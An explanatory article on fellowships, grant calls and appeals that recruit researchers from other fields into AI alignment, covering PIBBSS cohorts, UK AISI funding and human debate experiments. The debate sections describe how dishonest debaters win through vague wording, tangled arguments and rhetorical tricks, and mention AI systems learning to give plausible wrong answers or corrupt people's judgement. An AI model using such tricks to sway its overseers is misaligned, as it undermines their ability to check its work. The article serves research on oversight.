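# Cross-disciplinary fellowships and recruitment programs for AI alignment research

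## What are cross-disciplinary alignment programs, and why do they exist?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The concern behind this research is older than the field. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who put a purpose into a machine should be quite sure it is the purpose they want. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now funds alignment research. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the scope of this work as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control.

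A cross-disciplinary alignment program is a fellowship, grant call, workshop, residency or published appeal through which organisers try to bring people or ideas from fields other than machine learning into AI alignment research. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which engineers train systems on data instead of writing out their rules. A researcher's home field is the discipline she trained in before she encountered alignment problems, such as neuroscience or contract law.

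Newcomers to alignment encounter several kinds of research. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning systems built with today's machine-learning methods, for example by training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Interpretability researchers study what the internal computations of a neural network represent and do. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check themselves, such as a very long proof. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, decisions and agency are, and it can be done without studying any particular AI system. People from other fields might have useful expertise for this work. Neuroscientists have long inferred function from the activity of cells that nobody designed, and economists have studied extensively how to get honest work from someone who knows more than the person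 paying them.

### Why organisers look outside machine learning

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a mentored fellowship for aspiring alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. They said there were plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so employers wait for recruits who need little supervision. MATS chose the organisations itself and describes its findings as impressions, not measurements. But MATS supplies junior researchers, so it has no obvious motive to report that employers want more experienced people.

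This is a shortage of senior people, which does not by itself justify hiring biologists. The technical skills that employers listed to MATS (deeper machine-learning training and navigating a large codebase) are those of a machine-learning engineer. Organisers of cross-disciplinary programs therefore need a further argument for recruiting from other fields, and they have offered two.

One argument for cross-disciplinary programs is that established scientists already know how to choose a question and supervise a student, whatever the subject. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a research initiative founded in 2021 that runs fellowships for natural and social scientists, makes this argument to donors. It says that its researchers range from the middle of a PhD to full professor, and it mentions an assistant professor of mathematics who planned to put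 his own students on alignment questions after his fellowship. But a mathematics professor who is new to alignment also needs a mentor for a while, so these programs take up the time of scarce mentors before they produce new ones. PIBBSS had 14 mentors for the 20 fellows in its first cohort.

The other premise is that other disciplines have already made progress on some of the questions in alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, takes its summary of the relevant disciplines from Dafoe and colleagues: psychology for human cognition, law and policy for institutions, history and anthropology for culture, and economics and political science for problems of information, commitment and collective choice. The list is plausible, but it doesn't show that people from these disciplines have to take part, since computer scientists could read their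 work.

There is some evidence that social scientists and humanities scholars bring societal questions into AI research. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) examined 101,919 technical AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They trained a classifier to find sentences that express an ethical or social concern, and sorted the teams by their members' earlier publications. Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars built 35% of their papers around a societal question, compared with 8% for teams of computer scientists alone. Over the decade, however, the computer-science-only teams' share of all sentences expressing ethical or social concerns rose from 49.0% to 71.2%, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

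The study covers fairness, health care and misinformation as well as safety, so it does not show where alignment researchers come from. It also does not show whether the computer scientists handled social questions well. But if technical teams are taking up these questions anyway, organisers have to identify what a program can add that those teams would not have found themselves. Markus and colleagues put much the same question to their own colleagues in the social sciences.

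### Moving people and moving ideas

Organisers give two reasons for introducing, say, a neuroscientist to alignment, often both at once. She might transition into the field, which means making alignment her main subject for the long term, whether or not she changes employer. Or she might stay in neuroscience while alignment researchers use her ideas. When PIBBSS announced its first fellowship, for the summer of 2022, it described the purpose as knowledge transfer. In its review of that summer, PIBBSS listed among its original purposes both bringing insights from the fellows' disciplines to alignment researchers and attracting new talent.

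Suppose a neuroscientist, Marta, studies how the brain generates its own reward signals. She spends a three-month fellowship investigating whether her models apply to AI systems that learn the wrong goal from their training. Two years later, she runs experiments on language models at a safety nonprofit and has not read a neuroscience journal since she arrived. She counts as a successful career transition and raises the program's retention, the share of participants still doing alignment research at a stated time afterwards. But alignment has gained a capable researcher without gaining any ideas or methods from neuroscience.

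Suppose Marta returns to her laboratory when the fellowship ends. She writes one paper with her mentor about when an internally generated reward drifts away from the outcome it is supposed to track, and an alignment team uses the model to design a test. She never works on the subject again. She would count as a dropout in the retention figures, but if the aim was to move ideas between fields, she may be the program's best result.

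In either version, Marta might have been reading about alignment for a year before she applied, and might already have had her future mentor's email address. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. That effect can be close to zero even for an alumna with a very successful career.

Mixing the aims causes practical problems because they call for different program designs. Working full-time near other alignment researchers helps someone who wants to change fields, since they meet the people who will later recommend them. But requiring this keeps away a professor who would gladly have contributed an idea over a few weeks. The aims also conflict over publication. PIBBSS suspected that academic incentives had drawn its 2022 fellows towards papers and away from forum posts, which reach alignment researchers faster. Papers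 are a distraction for fellows who are leaving academia, but for those who are staying, a paper in their own field's journals may be the only way their colleagues hear of the problem.

### The types of program

The types differ most in what participants are expected to do. A published appeal is an article addressed to a discipline. In a mentored fellowship, a newcomer holds a fixed-term paid position and does a project with an experienced alignment researcher. In an autonomous fellowship, newcomers choose their own questions and use their home field's methods. In a grant call, or request for proposals, a funder publicly invites projects on topics it has named. In a residency, a researcher is hosted for a longer period of her own work. The table groups residencies with affiliate posts, in which a researcher is paid for six months or more to pursue an independent agenda with an organisation's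 support.

| Type | Typical length | Cost | Usual seniority | What the participant gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published appeal | One article | The writers' time | Any | Nothing, until a reader acts on it |
| Mentored fellowship | About three months | Roughly $30,000 per fellow at PIBBSS, plus mentors' time | PhD student to postdoc, sometimes professor | A season of full-time work, usually away from home |
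| Autonomous fellowship | Several months | Stipend and office, with little or no mentors' time | Doctoral student to faculty | Months away from the home department |
| Grant call | As long as the funded project | Varies widely by project | Mostly people who can lead a project | Time for other research; the post stays |
| Workshop | A few days | Travel, lodging and venue | Graduate student to professor | A few days |
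| Residency or affiliate post | Six months, sometimes extended to twelve | Roughly $50,000 per affiliate for six months at PIBBSS | Researchers who can direct their own work | Often the current job, though some hosts accept part-time work |

A fellow's stipend is the smaller part of what a fellowship costs. PIBBSS (2026) offers its next cohort $3,000 a month, or about $9,000 over three months, but it has told donors that one more fellow costs about $30,000, including accommodation, travel and research support. (The two figures date from different years, and PIBBSS warns that the larger may be an overestimate.) Computing can cost more than supporting the fellow, so philosophers, who need little of it, are less expensive to fund. The AI company Anthropic gives fellows in its mentored program about $15,000 a month for computing, so three months of it would exceed PIBBSS's estimate for an entire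 fellowship.

The factor in the last column probably affects who applies more than any other. A grant lets a professor keep her position, students and laboratory, so it is the easiest offer to accept but also the least likely to change her main subject. Some organisers have tried to make full-time posts easier to accept. PIBBSS set up its affiliate posts as full-time positions at $5,000 a month, but said it would consider part-time arrangements and could support people who did not want to leave their current research jobs.

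These types of program came into use over about seven years. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published the appeal "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". PIBBSS ran its first mentored fellowship in the summer of 2022. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hosted a group of philosophers as autonomous fellows, and that December OpenAI announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a grant call. PIBBSS began its affiliate program around the start of 2024. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund backed by government, charities and companies, and in 2026 it announced the first 60 awards. PIBBSS plans to open its first winter fellowship in Cape Town in November 2026.

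### Four stages every program has to manage

Organisers of every type of program have to reach people in another discipline, select among them, help them complete a first project and arrange a next step.

Recruiting researchers from other disciplines starts with explaining what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the term covers many distinct concepts, and recommends that researchers state which artifact they want to align and how they measure success. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite work from their own field. A political theorist who follows the ethics literature closely could therefore miss the safety literature almost entirely. In 2022, PIBBSS readily attracted philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, but had much less success with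 legal and political theorists. Workshop organisers can partly avoid this problem by choosing whom to invite. The September 2025 meeting described in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) had roughly equal numbers of participants from machine learning and the social sciences, and two experts with complementary training led each topic.

Outsiders are hard to select because their achievements are in another field. Employers told MATS Research that they put more trust in a reference from a colleague they know who has worked with the candidate than in credentials, interviews or even publications. An ecologist new to alignment has no such reference, so fellowship organisers have to judge her promise directly. PIBBSS applicants don't need a project when they apply. They send a CV and a short personal statement, then develop a proposal and find a mentor during the interview rounds. Grant-makers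 can rely more on the proposal itself. UK AISI scored more than 800 applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and asked 101 applicants for full proposals.

The newcomer's first project then has to apply what they know to a question that alignment researchers want answered. A philosopher of action can start on agent foundations with tools she already has, but the match is harder in prosaic alignment. After its first summer, PIBBSS concluded that applying ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to the study of how AI systems are trained required new concepts, and more familiarity with machine learning than its teaching had given the fellows. PIBBSS says it later began pairing theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers. Engineers, in turn, cannot always describe their own work in terms that humanities scholars can use,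 as *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* notes.

Continuation refers to what participants do after a program's funding ends. Some employers told MATS Research that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A long record in another discipline should help, since it is evidence of independence, but experience does not make the move easy. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 non-academic professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and policy called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Academics face an extra risk, because a gap in publications in their home field can make it hard to go back. For those who want to stay in alignment, an affiliate post provides another six months or a year to build a record in the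 field. Those who return to their departments need much less, perhaps a collaborator who keeps in touch and funding for one doctoral student.

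## Can a published appeal recruit a discipline?

A published appeal is the cheapest way to reach another discipline, but readers who want to act on it must do everything else themselves. Later appeals still cite *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving and Askell of OpenAI published in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. They wanted psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to run experiments on people, because they doubted that most AI safety researchers had the background to do it.

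### Why alignment might need experiments on people

Irving and Askell's argument starts with the assumption that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. To teach an AI system what people want, engineers can instead ask people many questions about which of two actions or outcomes is better, train a model to predict the answers, and then train the system to score well by that model.

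A system trained on people's answers learns the wrong thing if those answers are bad. People have biases, and they sometimes lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more reasoning than one person can do. The system may also have no standard for truth other than what people approve of, so it could learn to give plausible wrong answers without intending to deceive.

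Alignment researchers have proposed methods that help people judge better, for instance by showing them arguments for and against an answer. Whether these methods work depends on how people respond to arguments. In 2019, AI systems could not yet argue well in ordinary language, but Irving and Askell saw no reason to wait until they could, because people could take their place in experiments. Such an experiment would involve no machine learning, so a social scientist could run it without knowing any.

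The argument is weakest in its final steps. These experiments need people who can design them well, but a machine-learning researcher could learn to do that or find one collaborator who already can. Results from people arguing with each other may also not hold for machines. Irving and Askell admitted that such generalisation is "a hard ask".

### A debate, and what to measure in it

Their main example was debate, a method Irving and colleagues had proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge who knows less than either system picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Engineers train both systems only to win. The hope is that lying will lose, because an equally capable opponent will find the lie and show it to the judge.

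Irving and Askell built a small version of debate for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a puppy, and the judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it. At the end, each debater may also reveal a single pixel, the only evidence in the game that cannot be false. Red, who is honest, says the animal is a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue, who has to lie, says it is a cat and marks part of the same ear as a pointed one. Red replies that an ear at that angle would have part of a head next to it, and marks a spot where there is only brick. Blue claims the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red answers that there would then be an edge where the bricks cross in front of the animal. She marks a rectangle there that is all one colour, and Blue resigns.

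In informal games, the honest debater usually won. But a judge could also catch the liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI system might not have this difficulty, so a win of this kind would not be evidence about debate between machines. Experimental psychologists are practiced at finding such flaws before they collect data.

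A social scientist would first measure how often judges choose the honest debater and how their confidence changes from the start of a debate to the end. She could then test whether some judges are reliably better than others, whether they remain better on a different subject, and whether training or group discussion improves them. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges," following Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years.

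The quality of the judges matters because debate could make things worse. A judge who is willing to correct a bias once somebody points it out will benefit from hearing both sides, but one who enjoys having her prejudices confirmed will reward the debater who confirms them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability, and they did not know whether most people are above it.

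The debaters also have to be skilled, which is harder to arrange. Many people are reluctant or unpractised liars, so the honest side may win only because the liar was bad at lying. When Irving and Askell tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science, the layperson picked the liar. She had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater couldn't tell. In a second debate they let the judges ask questions throughout, and every judge chose correctly. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that the format could matter as much as the judge.

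### Who ran the experiments

The appeal had more support than most articles do. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers. OpenAI staff had already helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati, and the group was still meeting regularly.

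Experiments with people followed within months. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 and names the call for research on the human side of AI safety as one of the team's starting points. Irving was on the team, and in 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had hired Elizabeth Barnes to OpenAI. The debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

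The team first planned an experiment of a kind familiar to psychologists. They would show debate transcripts to large numbers of paid online judges and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing, or only a single explanation. They dropped this plan partly because online workers rushed, but also because the debates failed even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. After that, the team mostly debated among themselves, looking for one flaw at a time and changing the rules to fix it.

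One such flaw was that liars used vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The team responded by letting a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not confer with each other, and then quote any contradictions to the judge. With human debaters, they could only approximate the copies. This seemed to help, but the team then found that a liar could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither debater could locate the mistake in it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to this.

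This discovery about debate came from watching people, but it may not have needed social scientists. The failures were obvious without statistics, so the work shifted to inventing better rules, which is closer to theoretical computer science than to experimental psychology.

Alignment researchers at New York University later ran human debates, and their paper, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), cites the appeal. They hired half of the university's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the experiments. This was a sensible way to avoid poor liars, since competitive debaters practise defending positions they do not hold. The judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could quote verified passages from it. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half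 the time and the wrong answer the other half.

By 2026, AI systems could act as the debaters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an attempt to fix the judge's attention on an early piece of information. The side using the trick was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the team could separate the trick's effect from the effect of being right. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

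No trick had a statistically significant effect by itself, and the debates came from only four stories. Liu and colleagues also kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training a system to win debates would constantly reward tricks that work, and the system could find better ones than these.

In all three cases, the experimenters came to the question from AI research. The appeal may have persuaded AI researchers to run experiments on people, but there is much less evidence that it recruited people who run such experiments for a living. Even the first effect is uncertain, because the 2018 debate proposal had already called for tests with human judges as soon as possible, so some of this work would probably have happened anyway.

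### The appeal returns, with money

Irving later led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind and then became chief scientist at UK AISI, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. The appeal became part of UK AISI's agenda for funding research. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* sets out problems for potential applicants to the Alignment Project and credits Irving and Askell with inspiring the first group of problems.

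UK AISI's problems are more specific than the 2019 appeal's. In that appeal, Irving and Askell said they could not describe all the experiments they needed, because they lacked experience outside machine learning. UK AISI asks, for example, whether training improves if engineers give more weight to the answers people are confident about, and whether people give better ratings if they discuss their preferences first. It cites earlier experiments on how people pool their judgements, so a psychologist who works on group decisions can see at once which of her methods apply. It also asks for human tests of OpenAI's cross-examination rule and of a newer form of debate designed to handle tangled arguments. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers, including cognitive scientists.

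Cognitive scientists have since made the appeal themselves. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, proposed a half-day workshop for the discipline's 2026 annual conference and described it as "a call to arms". Konstantinos Voudouris is a cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team. The organisers asked what AI systems should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how AI changes people's values, and what human feedback really measures. They set aside half an hour for small groups to discuss which experiments would be most useful.

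Irving joined Voudouris, Xavier Roberts-Gaal, Marie Buhl and Christopher Summerfield to make a longer case for the cognitive and social sciences in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They name five weaknesses in human supervision, including limited attention and the difficulty of checking work outside one's expertise. Participants in the workshop described in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* most often mentioned a lack of theory about how people and AI systems interact as a barrier. The workshop's report notes that social and organisational psychologists have decades of theory about teamwork. This invitation is vaguer, because it welcomes psychologists but leaves them to work out what to do.

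| Appeal | Questions | Money or posts | Whom to approach | Credit in the home field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* | Seven broad questions, mostly about judges | Full-time posts at OpenAI | OpenAI and other AI safety groups | Little, since Distill was a machine-learning journal |
| UK AISI's agenda | Specific problems, several tied to earlier psychology experiments | Grants of up to £1 million | The Alignment Project | Depends on where grant-holders publish |
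| Voudouris and colleagues' workshop | Four broad questions, with time to propose experiments | Advice on UK AISI funding | A named organiser, with an email address | A place at the discipline's main conference |

### Does an appeal work without posts or journals?

An appeal may change little if readers who accept it have no post to apply for and no journal in which to publish the results. The history of the 2019 appeal mostly supports this. The first experiments that followed came from a salaried team at OpenAI. The article invited psychologists to talk and collaborate, but it offered no grants to those who wanted to keep their university jobs.

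She would also have had trouble publishing. Irving and Askell said their aim was engineering, so experimenters could train people who judge debates badly or leave them out. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in ordinary life, so reviewers at a psychology journal might well ask what an experiment with selected and coached judges adds. OpenAI's team posted its results on the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers would see them but a psychology hiring committee probably would not.

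Cognitive scientists now have better options. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) is in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, so the subject at least has a place in the discipline's literature. The organisers get credit for that publication, but someone who attends the workshop for four hours gains little she can put on a CV. Six speakers already had alignment talks to give, so the workshop may have done more to gather people who were already interested than to recruit new ones. It is too early to tell whether it changed anyone's research.

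Money alone is not enough either. PIBBSS paid fellows in 2022 and still attracted few legal and political theorists. The title "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" is broader than the work the paper describes, which suits people who design controlled experiments. An anthropologist or a historian could agree with the paper and still find no work in it for their own discipline.

Posts for social scientists in alignment still seem scarce. UK AISI says it has hired social scientists, but it lists them with cybersecurity and biology specialists, as experts on particular risks. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team were leaving to start a nonprofit, Resolution, with Timaeus, a group that studies the theory of how neural networks learn (Clark, 2026). Resolution, whose chief scientist is Irving, wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It plans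 to start with a selection from five research areas: scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory, the study of AI personas, and a mathematical approach to explaining what models know. Resolution says the list is open to additions, but so far it includes no psychology or other experimental social science.

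## How does the PIBBSS fellowship work, and what did its cohorts produce?

The PIBBSS fellowship gives each fellow a salary and a person to work with for three months. PIBBSS has run it since 2022 and has published reviews of the first three summers, explaining what it changed and why. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

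### From application to symposium

For the cohort that starts in November 2026, PIBBSS held three rounds of interviews after the written application. Candidates settled on a project and a mentor during these interviews.

In 2022, PIBBSS started its fellows on a six-week reading group about AI risk before the fellowship began. An opening retreat outside Oxford introduced them to the subject and to two areas of mathematics that alignment researchers often use: information theory, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Other sessions covered how to reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet and how to tell a good analogy from a bad one. Analogies are important in this program. For example, a biologist who joins because ant colonies seem to resemble groups of AI systems needs to notice where the resemblance ends.

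For most of the summer, fellows work on their projects with their mentors. The organisers also check in with fellows, comment on drafts and arrange talks by outside researchers. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the programme in summer 2023, let a handful of fellows work without a mentor when they liked the proposal and had enough evidence that the fellow could work alone. Since 2023, fellows have also written reports on their projects and presented the results at a public symposium.

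Before the 2022 program ended, fellows attended a second retreat, near Prague, where they presented unfinished work and asked for criticism. They also practised "double crux", a way of arguing in which two people look for a claim that would change both their minds. One disagreement they tried it on was whether representations play a different kind of role in human thought than in the behaviour of cells.

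### Whom the fellowship reached

PIBBSS had 121 applicants in 2022. It invited about 60 of them to do a work task, interviewed about 40 and filled 20 places. The work task let organisers judge applicants who had no references from alignment researchers.

By PIBBSS's approximate count, the 20 fellows included five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and the study of complex systems, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Six had almost no earlier exposure to AI risk. Ten knew about it but had not encountered the technical discussion, and the other four had encountered that discussion.

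The program did reach outsiders, as 16 of the 20 fellows were new to the technical side of the field. But 14 already knew about AI risk. The fellowship may be better at helping scientists who are already interested enter the field than at attracting those who have never thought about the problem. PIBBSS believed that 11 to 15 fellows gained significant exposure to alignment over the summer.

PIBBSS had trouble attracting legal and political theorists in 2022. Judging from the applicant pool, it also did badly in political economy, institutional economics and analytical sociology. The lack of social theorists is a large gap for an organisation with "Social Systems" in its name. PIBBSS did only moderately well at attracting applicants from biology and computational social science.

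The gap remained in 2023. A law professor joined that year, but most fellows still worked on natural or biological systems. Nora and Dusan said they had gained more traction in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory, but did not explain why. One possible reason is that a physicist or computational neuroscientist already uses much of the mathematics of machine learning, whereas a political theorist has to translate almost everything before she can tell whether she has something to offer.

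For 2025, PIBBSS recruited more directly, reserving up to six places for projects on cooperation. The money came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. PIBBSS listed the kinds of researchers it wanted, including behavioural economists, organisational psychologists, anthropologists who study cooperation and political scientists who study coalitions. It also promised $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant. The referral payment was probably sensible, because PIBBSS made the announcement on LessWrong, a forum whose readers mostly know about AI risk already, and a political scientist is more likely to hear about the fellowship from a friend who reads the forum than to read it herself.

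The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes one such project by an earlier fellow, Aron Vallinder, who studied groups of language models playing economic games. In a public goods game, for example, every player gains if all contribute to a common fund, but each does better by keeping her own money. Vallinder asked when stable norms of cooperation evolve among the models, a question that researchers of cultural evolution have long asked about people.

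### How the program changed

PIBBSS brought its fellows together for longer each year, and recruited more experienced people.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Place | Fellows' own choice, with an optional office in Prague | Remote for the first half, then Prague | London |
| Time together | Two retreats | Six weeks, plus two retreats of four to five days | Three months, plus an opening retreat |
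| Seniority | Mostly graduate level, though some had little research experience | Typically late PhD or postdoc | Higher again on average |
| Main changes | First year | Shared residency; project reports to give structure and accountability; a symposium to share results | Full summer in London for contact with other AI safety researchers; a dedicated program director; no closing retreat, to save money |

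PIBBSS shifted towards senior people because fellows with little research experience had found the first summer harder and had needed more structure than the program gave them. It became less willing to accept people below graduate level, and by 2023 the average fellow had about three more years of research experience than in 2022.

In 2024 the fellows worked at LISA, a shared AI safety office in London. Several said this was better than working at home, and PIBBSS reported closer contact with the wider field. But PIBBSS also listed cohesion within the cohort as something to improve, which is surprising after three months in the same office. The lack of a closing retreat may be one reason. PIBBSS had cut it for budget reasons, and later said a clear ending was more valuable than it had expected. Having many other researchers in the office to talk to may also have made the fellows less close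 to each other.

The program then grew again. In early 2025, PIBBSS said it had supported about 50 researchers, which matches the first three cohorts. By mid-2026 it counted more than 73 alumni. The 2025 call offered $3,000 a month, plus $1,000 for housing for those who had to move. In 2026, PrincInt raised the stipend to $4,000 a month plus housing support, and held the program in London from June to September.

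### Getting the research written down

PIBBSS's organisers estimated that at least 6 to 10 of their 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research in 2022. They gave a few examples, including work on how brains shape their own rewards and on how easily future AI systems could corrupt people's judgement, but did not link to the research.

When a reader asked why not, the organisers replied that much of the work was unpublished. Some fellows had submitted papers to academic venues, some wanted to develop their ideas further, and some projects were mainly for the mentor's own use. There was also some concern about publishing potentially hazardous ideas. One team had posted updates on the AI Alignment Forum, and the organisers offered to discuss a fuller evaluation with anyone assessing the program. These explanations are reasonable, but people outside PIBBSS had very little to check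 the estimate against, and the organisers named the shortage of shareable results as perhaps the main thing to fix.

To address this, the organizers had fellows write throughout the summer in 2023. Each fellow submitted a report at the start, middle and end, setting out the project's goal, the plan, and how the work might reduce the risk from AI. The reports also included a pre-mortem, in which fellows imagined that their project had failed and explained why. This is especially useful for scientists new to a field, who may not know that alignment researchers have already tried their idea, or that nobody can use the answer. The symposium then gave everyone a deadline and an audience of about 170 visitors.

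The written record did improve in 2023. Nora and Dusan list projects for all 18 fellows and mark only one as having submitted no written work. They credit the reports and their own closer attention to output for the improvement. But that year's fellows were also more experienced and spent six weeks working in the same place, and either change alone could have led to more writing.

PIBBSS found more of the 2024 cohort's work ready for publication. Magdalena Wache, for example, completed a full paper on cause and effect between different levels of description, and the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems accepted Vallinder's study as an extended abstract. One mentor described a project on interpretability as "a 70th percentile paper", which is more informative than most praise of this kind. (Not everyone was there to produce research. The journalist Shaun Raviv spent his fellowship studying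 AI safety so that he could write about it for a wider public.)

By 2024 the work had also moved closer to ordinary machine learning, with eight of the 12 projects about language models or how neural networks learn. The 2023 projects were more varied. For example, Matthew Lutz used his research on army ants to look for abilities that appear only when many AI systems act together, and Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. After the 2024 summer, PIBBSS said it wanted a better balance between technical and theoretical work.

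Findings about current language models have obvious readers and established places to publish, which ideas from ecology lack. An organiser who asks for polished results within three months could therefore get less of the unfamiliar thinking that outsiders were recruited to provide.

### A law professor on liability

Gabriel Weil joined the 2023 cohort as an assistant professor of law. His project, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is about how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they impose on others.

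Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant took too little care. This is difficult for advanced AI because nobody has settled what adequate care would be. Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm no matter how careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Weil's framework extends it to training and deploying advanced AI systems.

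Strict liability alone does not work for the largest harms, because no company can pay for them and no insurer would cover them. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

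Weil's framework therefore adds punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident first. To restore the missing $990 million of expected cost, a court would have to award $9.9 billion in punitive damages for that accident. The developer would then have a reason to fix the weakness before releasing the system, even though nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe.

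The example also shows that the idea is hard to apply, because a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened and justify an award close to the whole value of the company. The method also depends on smaller accidents with the same cause happening first, so there is no earlier case to bring if a dangerous system behaves well until it causes a catastrophe.

Weil drew nearly everything in this proposal from law, his home field. Both kinds of liability already existed there, and he applied them to a new danger. A machine-learning researcher would have been unlikely to think of punitive damages as a substitute for insurance. The framework gives companies a financial reason to pay for alignment research, but it doesn't help an engineer make a system do what people intend, so it belongs to AI governance more than to alignment.

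In their 2024 review, Nora and Dusan marked only one of the 18 projects, Weil's paper, as published, and they did not name a journal. They wrote the review within months of the symposium, too soon for most journals and conferences to have reviewed a paper.

### A biomedical researcher on features that occur together

Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, worked on interpretability during the 2024 fellowship. While a language model processes a word, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many of them.

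A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller system that researchers train to make this state easier to read. It has a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and it rewrites the state x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The numbers f₁, f₂ and f₃ measure how active each feature is. Training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given word. Researchers hope each remaining feature will stand for something a person can name, such as a place or a programming language. They can then collect the passages in which a feature is active and label the feature.

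Clarke found that features are not independent. If they were, two features that are each active on 1% of words would be active together on about one word in 10,000. The actual pattern was heavy-tailed, which means that a small number of combinations turn up far more often than the rest. This weakens the case for labelling features one at a time, which makes most sense if they are independent.

If some features usually appear together, the group may represent something that none of its members represents alone, as "hot dog" means something that neither "hot" nor "dog" does. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to find, say, a model's representation of deception would then have to search combinations of features as well as single ones, and there are far more combinations.

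Biomedicine's contribution is harder to identify. Biologists routinely study which genes are active at the same time and expect to find groups that work together, so the question may have occurred to Clarke more readily than to a computer scientist. But PIBBSS credits him with methodological rigour and does not mention any particular biological idea. By that account, his scientific training contributed more to alignment than any theory from biomedicine did.

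Clarke first published his results on the AI Alignment Forum, whose *PIBBSS* page lists the write-up as "Compositionality and Ambiguity: Latent Co-occurrence and Interpretable Subspaces". He was still preparing the findings for formal publication when PIBBSS reviewed the summer.

### Learning the rules of a society by watching it

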